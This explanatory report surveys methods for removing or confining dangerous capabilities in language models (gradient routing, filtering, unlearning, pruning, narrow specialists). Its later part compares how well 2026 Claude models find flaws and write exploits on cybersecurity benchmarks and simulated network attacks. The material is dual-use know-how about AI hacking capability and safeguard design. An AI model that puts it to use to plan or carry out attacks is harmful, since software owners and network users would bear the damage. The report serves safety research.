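A larger test had similarly mixed results. Cloud and colleagues took a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to one region. Deleting that region at first raised loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). The researchers then repaired the model with a little training on web text and briefly retrained it on virology. Loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above on web text, a selective but small effect. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the measurement hardly changed the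 virology figure, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

Igor Shilov and colleagues developed a less damaging version in *Beyond Data Filtering*. In every layer, they reserve a few neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, for the forget domain. Forget text updates only this reserved part. They switch the reserved part off for some of the text known to be harmless, which trains the rest of the network to work without it. The remaining text updates the whole network.

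The researchers measured how much unlabeled text on the topic to be forgotten leaks into the rest of the network by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After they deleted the part of the network reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 0.7%, whereas a filter that missed the same text would let the model learn from all of it. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

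Shilov and colleagues then removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Their method weakened the model's biology more than filtering out the biology articles did, and more than a stricter filter that also took out medicine, chemistry and earth science. It also slightly reduced general ability, by as much as training with 5 or 6% less compute would. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model, the same as after the stricter filter, whereas 13 million were enough after RMU.

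### Several profiles from one model

Roland and colleagues extended routing to several subjects at once in a method they call GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer contains a large block of neurons. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small module beside it for each special subject. The output of the enlarged block is a sum:

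output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Here x is the block's input, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if not. Everything else in the network, such as the attention heads, belongs to the core. The kind of text determines which parts run and which learn.

| Text in the batch | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core, sometimes with one random module | All the parts that ran |
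| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module always, core sometimes |
| Unlabeled | Core and all modules | All parts |

In the main experiment, the core learned from about half of the special-subject batches, so it received some direct training in virology. Roland and colleagues chose this because complete separation makes the whole model worse. The random modules in general batches prepare the core to work well whichever modules are on.

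The developer can switch a subject off by setting its m to zero or deleting the module. Gradually raising m from 0 to 1 restored the subject by degrees and left general performance unchanged.

In the first test, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million parameters on two million synthetic children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics each had their own module, and the other 44 went to the core. The core can be used alone or with any one module, which gives five profiles. For comparison, they also trained five separate models on filtered data. The figures are compute ratios, the inverse of the slowdown, so 1 means that the model predicts a topic as well as an ordinary model trained on everything.

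| Topic | Filtered model, trained on none of the four | GRAM, all modules off | GRAM, that topic's module on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Alien encounters | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

On the 44 general topics, GRAM stayed at about 0.94 in all five profiles. In one sample, the researchers gave the model the opening of a story in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring outside his home. The model had him find a small alien when the alien module was on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

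GRAM closely matches filtering here, and neither method can remove what a model learns from the rest of the data. Switching off the part of the network for stories about bygone eras lowered the ratio only from 0.93 to 0.90. A model that had never trained on those stories had the same ratio of 0.90, presumably because stories on other topics contain plenty of castles and grandparents.

### Virology, hacking, nuclear physics and Lisp

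The second test used real text and models with 800 million parameters. The core data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, general scientific papers and computer code. Four special domains each added about 40 million tokens: virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics documents, and code in Lisp, an old and now uncommon programming language. Lisp stood in for a specialized or private codebase, and the core data contained code only in other languages.

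Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering, with MaxEnt, and with adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a finished model. They trained one adapter per domain on top of a filtered model whose own weights stayed frozen. The table gives their compute ratios, averaged over five profiles of the same kind.

| Method | General text | Retained domains | Removed domains | Removed domains after brief retraining |
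|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering plus adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Unlearning looks like the most effective way to remove a domain before retraining, but is clearly the least effective afterwards, while GRAM stays close to filtering. GRAM also did better than filtering on the domains it kept. Roland and colleagues attribute this to transfer between domains, since each filtered model was trained on at most one of the four. But GRAM also trained on special-domain text three or four times as often as its share of the data would imply, which may explain some of the difference.

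The main practical gain is a saving in compute. Training five filtered models takes five runs, while GRAM produced all five profiles with the compute of one. Adapters saved as much and performed about as well, so keeping the domains separate seems to matter more than the method used. A developer who wants only one profile saves no compute with either method, because a single filtered model also takes one run.

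GRAM did better than adapters when several domains were switched on together. With all four modules active, a combination that never occurred in training, GRAM's ratios were about 0.95 for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics and 0.90 for general text. With all four adapters active, the ratio fell to 0.78 for virology and 0.76 for general text. Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and covering them all by filtering would require 16 separate models.

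GRAM also did better with incomplete labels. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabeled text as general, and both left the removed domains at 0.85. GRAM lowered them to 0.60, with slightly lower general ability (0.96, compared with 0.99). Some of this advantage was shallow, since brief retraining raised GRAM's figure to 0.76 and left filtering's at 0.85. The labels were also removed at random, whereas a real classifier probably misses the least typical documents. Absorption may work less well on text that looks unlike the labeled examples.

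### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The third test repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, increasing the training data in proportion. It left virology on, so the figures for removed domains are averages over the other three.

| Parameters | General text, GRAM | Removed domains, filtering | Removed domains, GRAM | Removed domains after brief retraining, GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
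| 50 million | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| 200 million | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 800 million | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

GRAM performed about the same as filtering at every model size, and both fell further behind ordinary models as the models grew. Roland and colleagues tentatively suggest that a small model mostly learns how language works in general, which it can pick up from any text. A large model has already learned this, they suggest, so more of its further improvement in nuclear physics has to come from text about nuclear physics.

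Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, the bigger models were still better at the removed domains than the smaller ones, as in the medical filtering experiments.

The last column also looks more impressive than it should, because the retraining test became much less demanding as the models grew. Retraining always used about half a million tokens per domain, which was more than a fifth of the text on each domain in the smallest model's training data but only about 0.2% in the largest model's. We therefore can't tell from this test how much of the improvement came from better separation. The two largest sizes also had only one run each. In the 5-billion-parameter run, GRAM's ratio for virology jumped to 1.51. Roland and colleagues attribute the jump to a change in how they combined updates and expect it to disappear with better settings.

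### What does switching off cybersecurity remove?

The averages hide large differences between domains. In the 800-million-parameter model with only the virology module on, the ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity, equivalent to slowdowns of about 14, 1.5 and 1.3 times. Without its cybersecurity module, the model still predicted security papers as well as an ordinary model did three-quarters of the way through training. Web pages and general papers cover much of what security papers discuss, whereas the model could hardly learn Lisp's distinctive notation from other data. The published averages imply that the ratio for virology falls to roughly 0.7 when its module is off.

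Even a much lower figure wouldn't show that the model was bad at hacking. The cybersecurity data consisted of academic papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. Loss measures how well a model predicts the wording of those papers. In a few example sentences that Roland and colleagues examined word by word, switching off a module mainly affected technical terms, such as "fission" in nuclear physics and "attack" in cybersecurity. A hacker needs some of that vocabulary, but also has to read an unfamiliar program, notice that it doesn't check input that it should, and write code that exploits the mistake.

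Much of the skill needed to carry out a cyberattack is programming. The core learned programming from 2.4 billion tokens of code, 60 times as much text as the cybersecurity module received, and it keeps that skill when the module is switched off. The model might lose the names of published attacks but keep most of the ability to carry one out. Roland and colleagues didn't test this, since they measured only loss. A developer could put programming in a module too, but then the public version would program poorly.

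Cloud and colleagues describe such abilities as entangled and accept that removing one may unavoidably harm the others. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* likewise warns that some dual-use abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly from general knowledge. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

GRAM also covers only pretraining. Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation. If a developer rewarded the pretrained model for solving programming tasks with every module off, whatever it learned about exploiting software would go into the core, which can't be switched off. Routing could in principle continue during post-training. Cloud and colleagues used routing while training a small agent by reinforcement learning to walk to diamonds or ghosts on a grid of 25 squares.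 When an episode was labeled with the destination the agent had reached, they sent the updates to the part of the network assigned to that destination. Afterwards they could use the diamond part alone, even though most of the training episodes had no label. But the agent's two tasks were easier to tell apart than finding a bug to fix and finding one to exploit, which are much the same task.

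## Can a strong model be trained in one domain alone?

A developer can train a model on only one domain, instead of filtering, routing or unlearning a subject to remove it from a general model. Several systems built this way are extremely good in their domain and have no other abilities.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess from the rules alone. It played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours, and training adjusted its network to predict strong moves and the likely winner. It then beat Stockfish, a program that already played far better than any person. The same method worked for Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but each game needed its own network.

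AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape a chain of amino acids folds into, which no person can do by looking at the chain. In 2020 it won the field's blind competition, with many predictions about as accurate as laboratory measurements. AlphaGeometry, from 2024, is closer to what people call reasoning. Its language model was trained only on 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs. The model suggested points and lines to add to a diagram, and a separate program used exact rules to work out what followed. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, close to the average gold medalist's 25.9. The rule-based program could solve 14 of the problems alone.

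These systems had advantages that are missing in most kinds of work. A chess game has a winner, a computer can check a proof, and researchers can compare a predicted protein structure with the measured one. Self-play and theorem generators supply as much training data as the developer can pay for. AlphaFold instead learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had determined over decades. The designers also built much knowledge of the task into each system, such as a search through possible moves or the geometry of molecules. None of the systems had to understand a question in ordinary language.

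Some recent puzzle solvers show how small a network trained in one domain can be. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced Sudoku-Extreme, a test made up largely of puzzles that people find exceptionally hard. *Less is More* (2025) trained a network with 5 million parameters on only 1,000 such puzzles, each shuffled in 1,000 ways that keep to the rules. The network refines its answer by repeatedly passing it through the same few layers, and it solved about 87% of the test puzzles. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) raised this to 98.75% without retraining, by making 100 randomly varied attempts at each puzzle and keeping the one that the network scored highest.

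The same design does much worse when the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle. In ARC-AGI, the solver must infer a new rule from a few examples of colored grids. A version with 7 million parameters, trained separately for this task, scored 44.6% on the first edition and 7.8% on the harder second one. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the design's results depend on heavy use of altered training examples and on combining many attempts. Networks like these only take in and produce grids, so they can't receive a question about anything else.

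### When a narrow skill needs broad training

Open-ended reasoning may be harder to learn alone because it draws on many other skills. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built an artificial task to find out when relying on other skills makes a skill harder to learn alone.

Each example in the task is a string of random zeros and ones. The answer depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, and the network has to learn which positions count. Someone who knows all but one of these positions can still only guess the answer.

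In the main experiment, the strings have 64 of these positions. There are four simple skills, each using four positions that no other simple skill uses. Extra bits at the start of the string indicate which skill to apply. When the bits for all four skills are on, the network must apply the composite skill, which is to give the answer for all 16 positions together.

A network that has the simple skills only has to combine four results to get the composite answer. If the four counts are odd, even, odd and odd, their sum is odd, so the composite answer is "odd". Without the simple skills, the network has to find the right 16 positions directly. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four.

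Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple skills and the composite one, so only a fifth of the examples were of the composite skill. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the networks learned the composite skill, most of them within 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on the composite skill alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples.

These networks had two hidden layers, so the first could compute the simple answers and the second could combine them. With only one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite skill, and they took much longer. This supports the explanation, but the explanation can't be complete, because broad training also helped the networks with one hidden layer.

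Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The extra training covered exactly the four parts of the composite skill, so the experiment shows the value of learning prerequisites but doesn't test whether unrelated subjects help. A developer who knew the prerequisites of theorem proving could in principle teach only those. In practice nobody has a list of them, and training on everything is an easy way to include them.

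The result also suggests that it may be hard to keep a dangerous skill out of a model. If a model has learned all the parts of the skill for legitimate reasons, a few examples may be enough to teach it the whole skill.

### Cutting a general model down to one skill

If a skill needs broad training, a developer could train a general model first and then remove everything except that skill. Michaud and colleagues tried this by pruning (deleting parts of a network). They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much the loss on the wanted skill changed, and deleted the neurons that changed it least.

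They began with networks that had learned two unrelated composite skills, each built from its own three simple skills. As they deleted neurons, the wanted skill got worse quickly, but a little retraining brought it back. The retraining was too short to teach the skill from nothing, so the pruning must have left much of its machinery intact. But even after the heaviest pruning that the wanted skill could withstand, a little retraining often restored part of the unwanted skill too. How much came back depended strongly on the network's random initial weights.

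Pruning worked better after they continued training on the wanted skill with a penalty on every neuron in use:

penalty = λ × sum over neurons of √(sum of the squares of the neuron's weights)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the square root, the pressure on a neuron doesn't fade as its weights shrink, so the weights of neurons that contribute little reach zero. In the example Michaud and colleagues show in detail, they could then prune more heavily without losing the wanted skill, and could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

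They also compared pruning with other ways to make a small specialist. For recognizing handwritten even digits, pruning a general network produced smaller networks than training from scratch or distillation did with the same amount of training data. They then tried to specialize Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta, in predicting Python code. Pruning followed by retraining again beat the alternatives for a given size and amount of new data. This comparison favors pruning because it doesn't count the vast amount of text Meta had already used to train the model.

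After moderate retraining, Llama models pruned at random were as good at Python as those pruned by importance. Evidently, this method could not find a compact set of Python neurons in the network. Gradient routing tries to solve this problem by assigning the neurons in advance.

Michaud and colleagues didn't test the pruned digit and language models outside the domain each was meant to keep, which is the most important test for capability shaping. A pruned Python model may therefore have kept much of its other knowledge. They also say that a better pruning method might separate skills more cleanly. They suggest that pruning can work only if a model's intelligence is a large collection of task-specific circuits that a developer could extract, rather than a single, indivisible algorithm.

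### Small models trained for mathematics and code

Several small language models have become very good at mathematics. Researchers at Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, trained two of them, described in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Both models learned from worked solutions and then from rewards for correct answers. The table shows their accuracy on a US mathematics competition (AIME), programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

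| Model | Parameters | Competition mathematics (%) | Programming (%) | Graduate science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 74.4 (2025 exam) | 51.1 | 46.7 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 (2026 exam) | 80.2 | 70.2 |

On the 2025 exam, the smaller VibeThinker model beat the first version of DeepSeek R1, which has over 400 times as many parameters and scored 70.0. On the 2026 exam, the larger VibeThinker model matched DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion. But in graduate science, the smaller model scored 20 to 40 points below leading models, and the larger one also trailed the strongest.

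Xu and colleagues explain this pattern with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that reasoning about checkable problems consists of a few reusable operations, such as searching, respecting constraints and correcting errors, which fit into a small network. Factual knowledge can't be compressed as much, so a model needs many parameters to store it. If they are right, a developer could get a strong reasoner with large gaps in its knowledge just by building a small model.

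The scores fit the hypothesis but don't test it well. VibeThinker-3B was also trained on science questions, so its science score doesn't really show how it performs outside its training domains. Nobody trained a large model the same way for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from size and how much from the emphasis on mathematics and code. Using a small network would also be an imprecise way to shape capabilities, because it limits factual knowledge of every kind, useful or dangerous, and the model would keep its programming skill, which matters for hacking.

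Neither model was trained in one domain alone. VibeThinker-3B started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which was pretrained on broad text and then on a lot of code. Its later training included general conversation as well as mathematics, and much larger models wrote the worked solutions. The smaller VibeThinker also started from a pretrained model, which scored 4.3% on the 2025 exam. Its advertised training cost of $7,800 leaves out that pretraining. These models are evidence that a small network can be strong in a narrow domain, but not that a network can become strong in one without any broad training.

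### The case for deliberate specialists

*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should build some models to be narrow from the start. The word "monotropic" comes from a theory of autistic attention, according to which some people concentrate on a few interests instead of spreading their attention widely. The paper defines a monotropic model as one that learns from data in a single well-defined domain, generated by validated physical, mathematical or logical models. It should be reliable inside that domain and explicitly incompetent outside it.

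Their central argument is that a network has a limited number of parameters, so one that stores only engineering knowledge should be better at engineering than a network of the same size that also has to store poetry and politics. They conjecture that, for a fixed amount of compute, a model's reliability multiplied by the breadth of its abilities can't exceed some limit. They cite AlphaFold 2 as a precedent.

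They also make an argument about safety. The expected harm from a model's mistakes is

expected harm = sum over domains of (share of questions × error rate × harm per error)

A model that makes almost no errors in its own domain and refuses everything else would bring this sum close to zero. But the formula covers accidental errors and has no term for someone deliberately using a correct answer to do harm.

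Leitão Filho and colleagues built Mini-Enedina, a model with 37.5 million parameters that analyzes how rotating shafts bend and wear out under load. It was trained on 60,000 problems in Portuguese, each with a solution that a numerical program had computed and checked. On another 6,000 problems, its perplexity was about 1.08, which means it gave the correct token a probability of about 93% on average. Every answer passed the automatic checks of structure and "numerical grounding".

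This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that much of each answer is standard code and formatting, which are easy to predict. The test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, and no engineer judged the answers. On the most advanced problems, Mini-Enedina ended its answer correctly only 85% of the time. The program that produced the training data could already solve these problems, so the model mainly learned to imitate that program.

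The paper also doesn't compare Mini-Enedina with a general model of similar size fine-tuned on the same 60,000 problems. Its main claim needs this comparison, because without it nobody knows whether leaving other domains out of training made Mini-Enedina any better at shafts. The capacity argument assumes that domains are mostly independent, but training in one domain often helps in another, as the experiments on transfer showed. Leitão Filho and colleagues expect a specialist with a billion parameters to beat a general model 100 times larger at structural mechanics, but haven't tested this.

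Mini-Enedina is incompetent outside its domain. When asked about history or literature, it repeats tokens and produces nothing coherent. A user would notice this failure immediately, although the safety argument requires a refusal. The incoherent output is also good evidence that the model lacks the ability, since it was trained on nothing else.

### General models enter a specialist's field

Michaud and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most competent AI system in any domain was a general one. Protein design is a useful test of that claim, because specialized models have dominated it. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes a specialized model, GPT-4b micro, which the company trained on protein data enriched with evolutionary and functional context.

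In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose GPT-6 models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to a chosen place on one of five human proteins. It worked out three-dimensional shapes without using a specialized biology model.

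Specialized models then did much of the remaining work. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids that should fold into each shape, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 selected the candidates worth making. OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, tested 322 of them and found evidence of binding in 35, or 10.9%. Every target had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 were for a single target and only one was for the hardest. The 10.9% success rate is for the combined process. GPT-6.2's shapes might have done worse if the specialized models hadn't first removed the weakest candidates.

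Given known structures, GPT-6 models also designed new amino-acid sequences for proteins that bind two targets. The binding rates were 85% for one target and 62% for the other. When the models redesigned parts of antibodies, about two-thirds of the variants still bound. These tasks are easier because the model starts from a structure that already works.

Specialized models probably still have a better success rate for new binders. The Chinese news report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (凤凰网, 2026) compares OpenAI's 10.9% with the 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper. Reported rates for newer specialized models are higher. *PXDesign* (2025) gives 20 to 73% on five of six targets, and NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* gives 63.5% on one target and 40 to 50% on a family of others. The developers chose different targets and may have counted successes differently, so we can't tell from these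 figures how far behind GPT-6.2 is.

OpenAI's models beat specialist models on some protein tasks and lose on others. On a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of the designs from an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded, compared with 27.8% for the specialist RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. On a test of predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93% and the specialist DiffDock-L scored 50%. Faisal notes, however, that some benchmark scores may partly reflect memorized public structures. Specialists remain far ahead at AlphaFold's original task, predicting a protein's structure from its sequence alone. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, ESMFold2 averaged 0.93 and OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38.

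Other researchers are adding the missing skill by connecting a specialized part to a general model. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen language model to pass information about each amino acid to a pretrained component that produces the protein's structure. After this training, the model's accuracy on 350 general questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 more wrong answers, though some of the drop could be chance on a test of that size.

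GPT-6.2 was able to produce proteins that bind, partly because other programs handled tasks that it could not do or did less well. Where good specialized programs are publicly available, a general model that can write code may be able to run them, even if its own training left out the skills they provide. A developer who wanted a general model to be weak at protein design would therefore have to consider the programs it can run as well as its weights.

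## What happened when a leading developer avoided training on cybersecurity?

The experiments on filtering, routing and unlearning mostly used models far smaller than the ones people use every day. Cybersecurity provides some evidence about larger ones. In 2026 Anthropic released two Claude models that it had deliberately not trained on cybersecurity tasks, and gave them the same tests as another of its models that was exceptionally good at hacking. Nobody designed this as an experiment, but the results show how much hacking a model can learn without targeted practice, and which skills it learns last.

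### The Claude models of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave it only to a limited group of partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and then write exploits for them. Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, was good at finding flaws but almost never exploited them on its own. Starting from flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the team repeated the exercise.

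Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they had not explicitly trained the model to do this. They said the skills were a by-product of the model getting better at programming, reasoning and working on its own, which also made it better at repairing flaws.

Outside groups agreed that Mythos Preview was a large step forward. Epoch AI called it a major advance in exploit development after gathering results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes it as a step up in a field where scores were already rising quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI models' hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear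 all cyberattack simulations* (2026), Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

A week after the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the public. According to the launch post, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, meaning it tried to lower them while leaving other abilities alone. The post gives no method and no estimate of how well it worked.

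The scores don't clearly show whether the effort worked either. CyberGym asks a model to reproduce a known flaw in open-source software from a short description. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 73.8%, although the newer model was better on most other benchmarks. A modest reduction in cybersecurity ability might produce this result. But a web-search score fell by 4.4 points in the same comparison, presumably without anyone intending it, so a fall of 0.7 points is poor evidence that the effort worked. Opus 4.7 was also far behind Mythos Preview, but Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as less capable in general.

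Opus 4.8 followed on May 28 and Opus 5 on July 24. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) states that the company "intentionally avoided" training either model on cyber tasks. Avoiding training on a skill differs from trying to reduce it. Opus 4.8 was better at hacking than Opus 4.7. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, the share of Firefox trials that ended in a full exploit rose from 1.2% to 8.8%, and the CyberGym score rose to 78.8%. Part of this rise could come from Anthropic ending its earlier attempt to reduce cyber skills, if it did end it. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were about equal at finding and exploiting flaws without hints.

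Anthropic has disclosed much less about how Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, became skilled at cybersecurity. Its system card describes the training data only in general terms, as public web text, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The cybersecurity chapter covers test scores and safeguards but not whether the model was trained on cybersecurity tasks. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) lists the training data and methods as undisclosed.

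The April statement was only about Mythos Preview, though it may also hold for Mythos 5. It rules out less than the later statements about the Opus models. A developer that "did not explicitly train" a model to hack might still have included security problems among its programming exercises, while one that intentionally avoided cyber tasks presumably tried to keep them out. The later statements cover only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so they aren't evidence about newer models such as Opus 5.5.

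### How close did Opus 5 come?

The system card for Opus 5 compares it with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Anthropic ran the tests with its blocking safeguards off, so the scores reflect the models more than the filters around them.

In OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test, a model gets one of about 830 entry points into open-source programs and has to find a flaw without hints, then take it as far as it can toward an exploit. In the Firefox test, the model gets crashes that Opus 4.6 found in an old version of the browser and has to produce a working exploit, without some of the browser's usual protections in place. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with many dependent stages on a simulated network. ExploitBench, mentioned earlier with Fable 5, tracks 16 milestones on the way to taking over Chrome's JavaScript engine.

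The last column of the table shows how much of the distance between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 the new model covered:

share of the gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, some flaw found (% of targets) | 38.5 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 99% |
| Firefox, at least partial control (% of trials) | 68.8 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 87% |
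| ExploitBench, average milestones out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits (number) | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, full exploits (% of trials) | 8.8 | 52.4 | 88.4 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench (% solved) | 24.4 | 33.7 | 47.0 | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits (number of targets) | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

(The Mythos 5 card gives Opus 4.8 a success rate of 61.5% in the first row. That is evidently a slip, because Opus 4.8's own card gives 61.5% as the share of targets on which it failed.)

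Opus 5 nearly caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but it was further behind at finishing exploits and carrying out long attacks. This was clearest in the Firefox trials, where Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 218 of 250 trials and turned 131 of those (60%) into full exploits. Mythos 5 gained at least partial control in 225 trials and turned 221 of those (98%) into full exploits. Even at this step, its weakest, Opus 5 did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which produced full exploits in 22 of 172 (13%).

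Some of these comparisons are less solid than others. On OSS-Fuzz, any crash that involves a memory error counts as finding a flaw, so two models can find flaws equally often even if one finds more serious ones. The counts of complete exploits are small. If two models were equally good and their successes were independent, 17 successes would split at least as unevenly as 4 and 13 about one time in twenty. The version of CyScenarioBench that Anthropic ran has only nine challenges. The Firefox gap, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

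The gap between the models also seems to depend on how much time they have. ExploitGym is a public collection of 869 known flaws, each of which a model must turn into a working exploit. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per problem, but it fell behind when they had six, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). One weakness of this test is that each model judged whether its own exploits used the intended flaw.

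Lack of persistence may explain a little of the shortfall. In one version of ExploitBench, the test software prompted a model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. Opus 5 averaged 9.62 milestones without this prompt and 10.14 with it. The table shows the score with the prompt, which is the fairer measure of capability.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and found that it performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. The institute builds these networks with weaknesses that are common in real ones, such as outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. The model starts inside the network and has to move from machine to machine to reach a goal, such as copying protected data.

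On a company network called "The Last Ones", Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for Mythos 5, a difference that could easily be luck. "Doing Life" is a similar network with basic defenses, including antivirus software on every machine. No model has completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. On "Cooling Tower", an imitation of an industrial control system, Opus 5 got further on average than Mythos 5 but not as far as Mythos Preview, the only model to have finished it.

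These results seem inconsistent with the exploit tests because the two measure different skills. An attacker can get through the institute's networks by recognizing and combining known kinds of weakness, while the Firefox and Chrome tests require a new exploit against software that experts have spent years protecting. Opus 5 lagged at creating new exploits, and getting through the networks may not require much of that skill.

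Many real attacks may not demand much of it either. The institute judged that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access to them. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 might make no difference to a criminal with that aim. The institute qualified its judgment because its test networks are small and nobody responds when an attack sets off an alarm. CyScenarioBench includes monitoring that responds to the attacker, which may be one reason Opus 5 did worse than Mythos 5 there.

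Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity but still gave it blocking classifiers much like Fable 5's, because the model's abilities in some cases approached those of Mythos 5.

### Why programming skill becomes hacking skill

Carlini and colleagues' search for flaws shows how much hacking has in common with ordinary programming. They put Mythos Preview on an isolated computer with a program and its source code, and gave it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. In a typical attempt, the model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and repeated these steps as needed. A programmer tracking down an ordinary bug does the same things.

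The best-known result was the discovery of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. The flaw came from two mistakes in the code that handles network traffic. One was normally harmless, and the other was in code that normally never ran. To find the flaw, the model had to work out that an unusual input could make the two combine. Nobody had published the flaw, so the model couldn't have looked it up. Knowledge of how networks work helped, but much of the task was careful reasoning about code.

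So it is particularly hard to keep a model weak in cybersecurity. In Goudarzi and colleagues' mathematics experiments, training on the same method helped more than training on the same topic. Finding a security flaw uses programming methods on a slightly different topic, and developers train their models more heavily on programming than on almost anything else.

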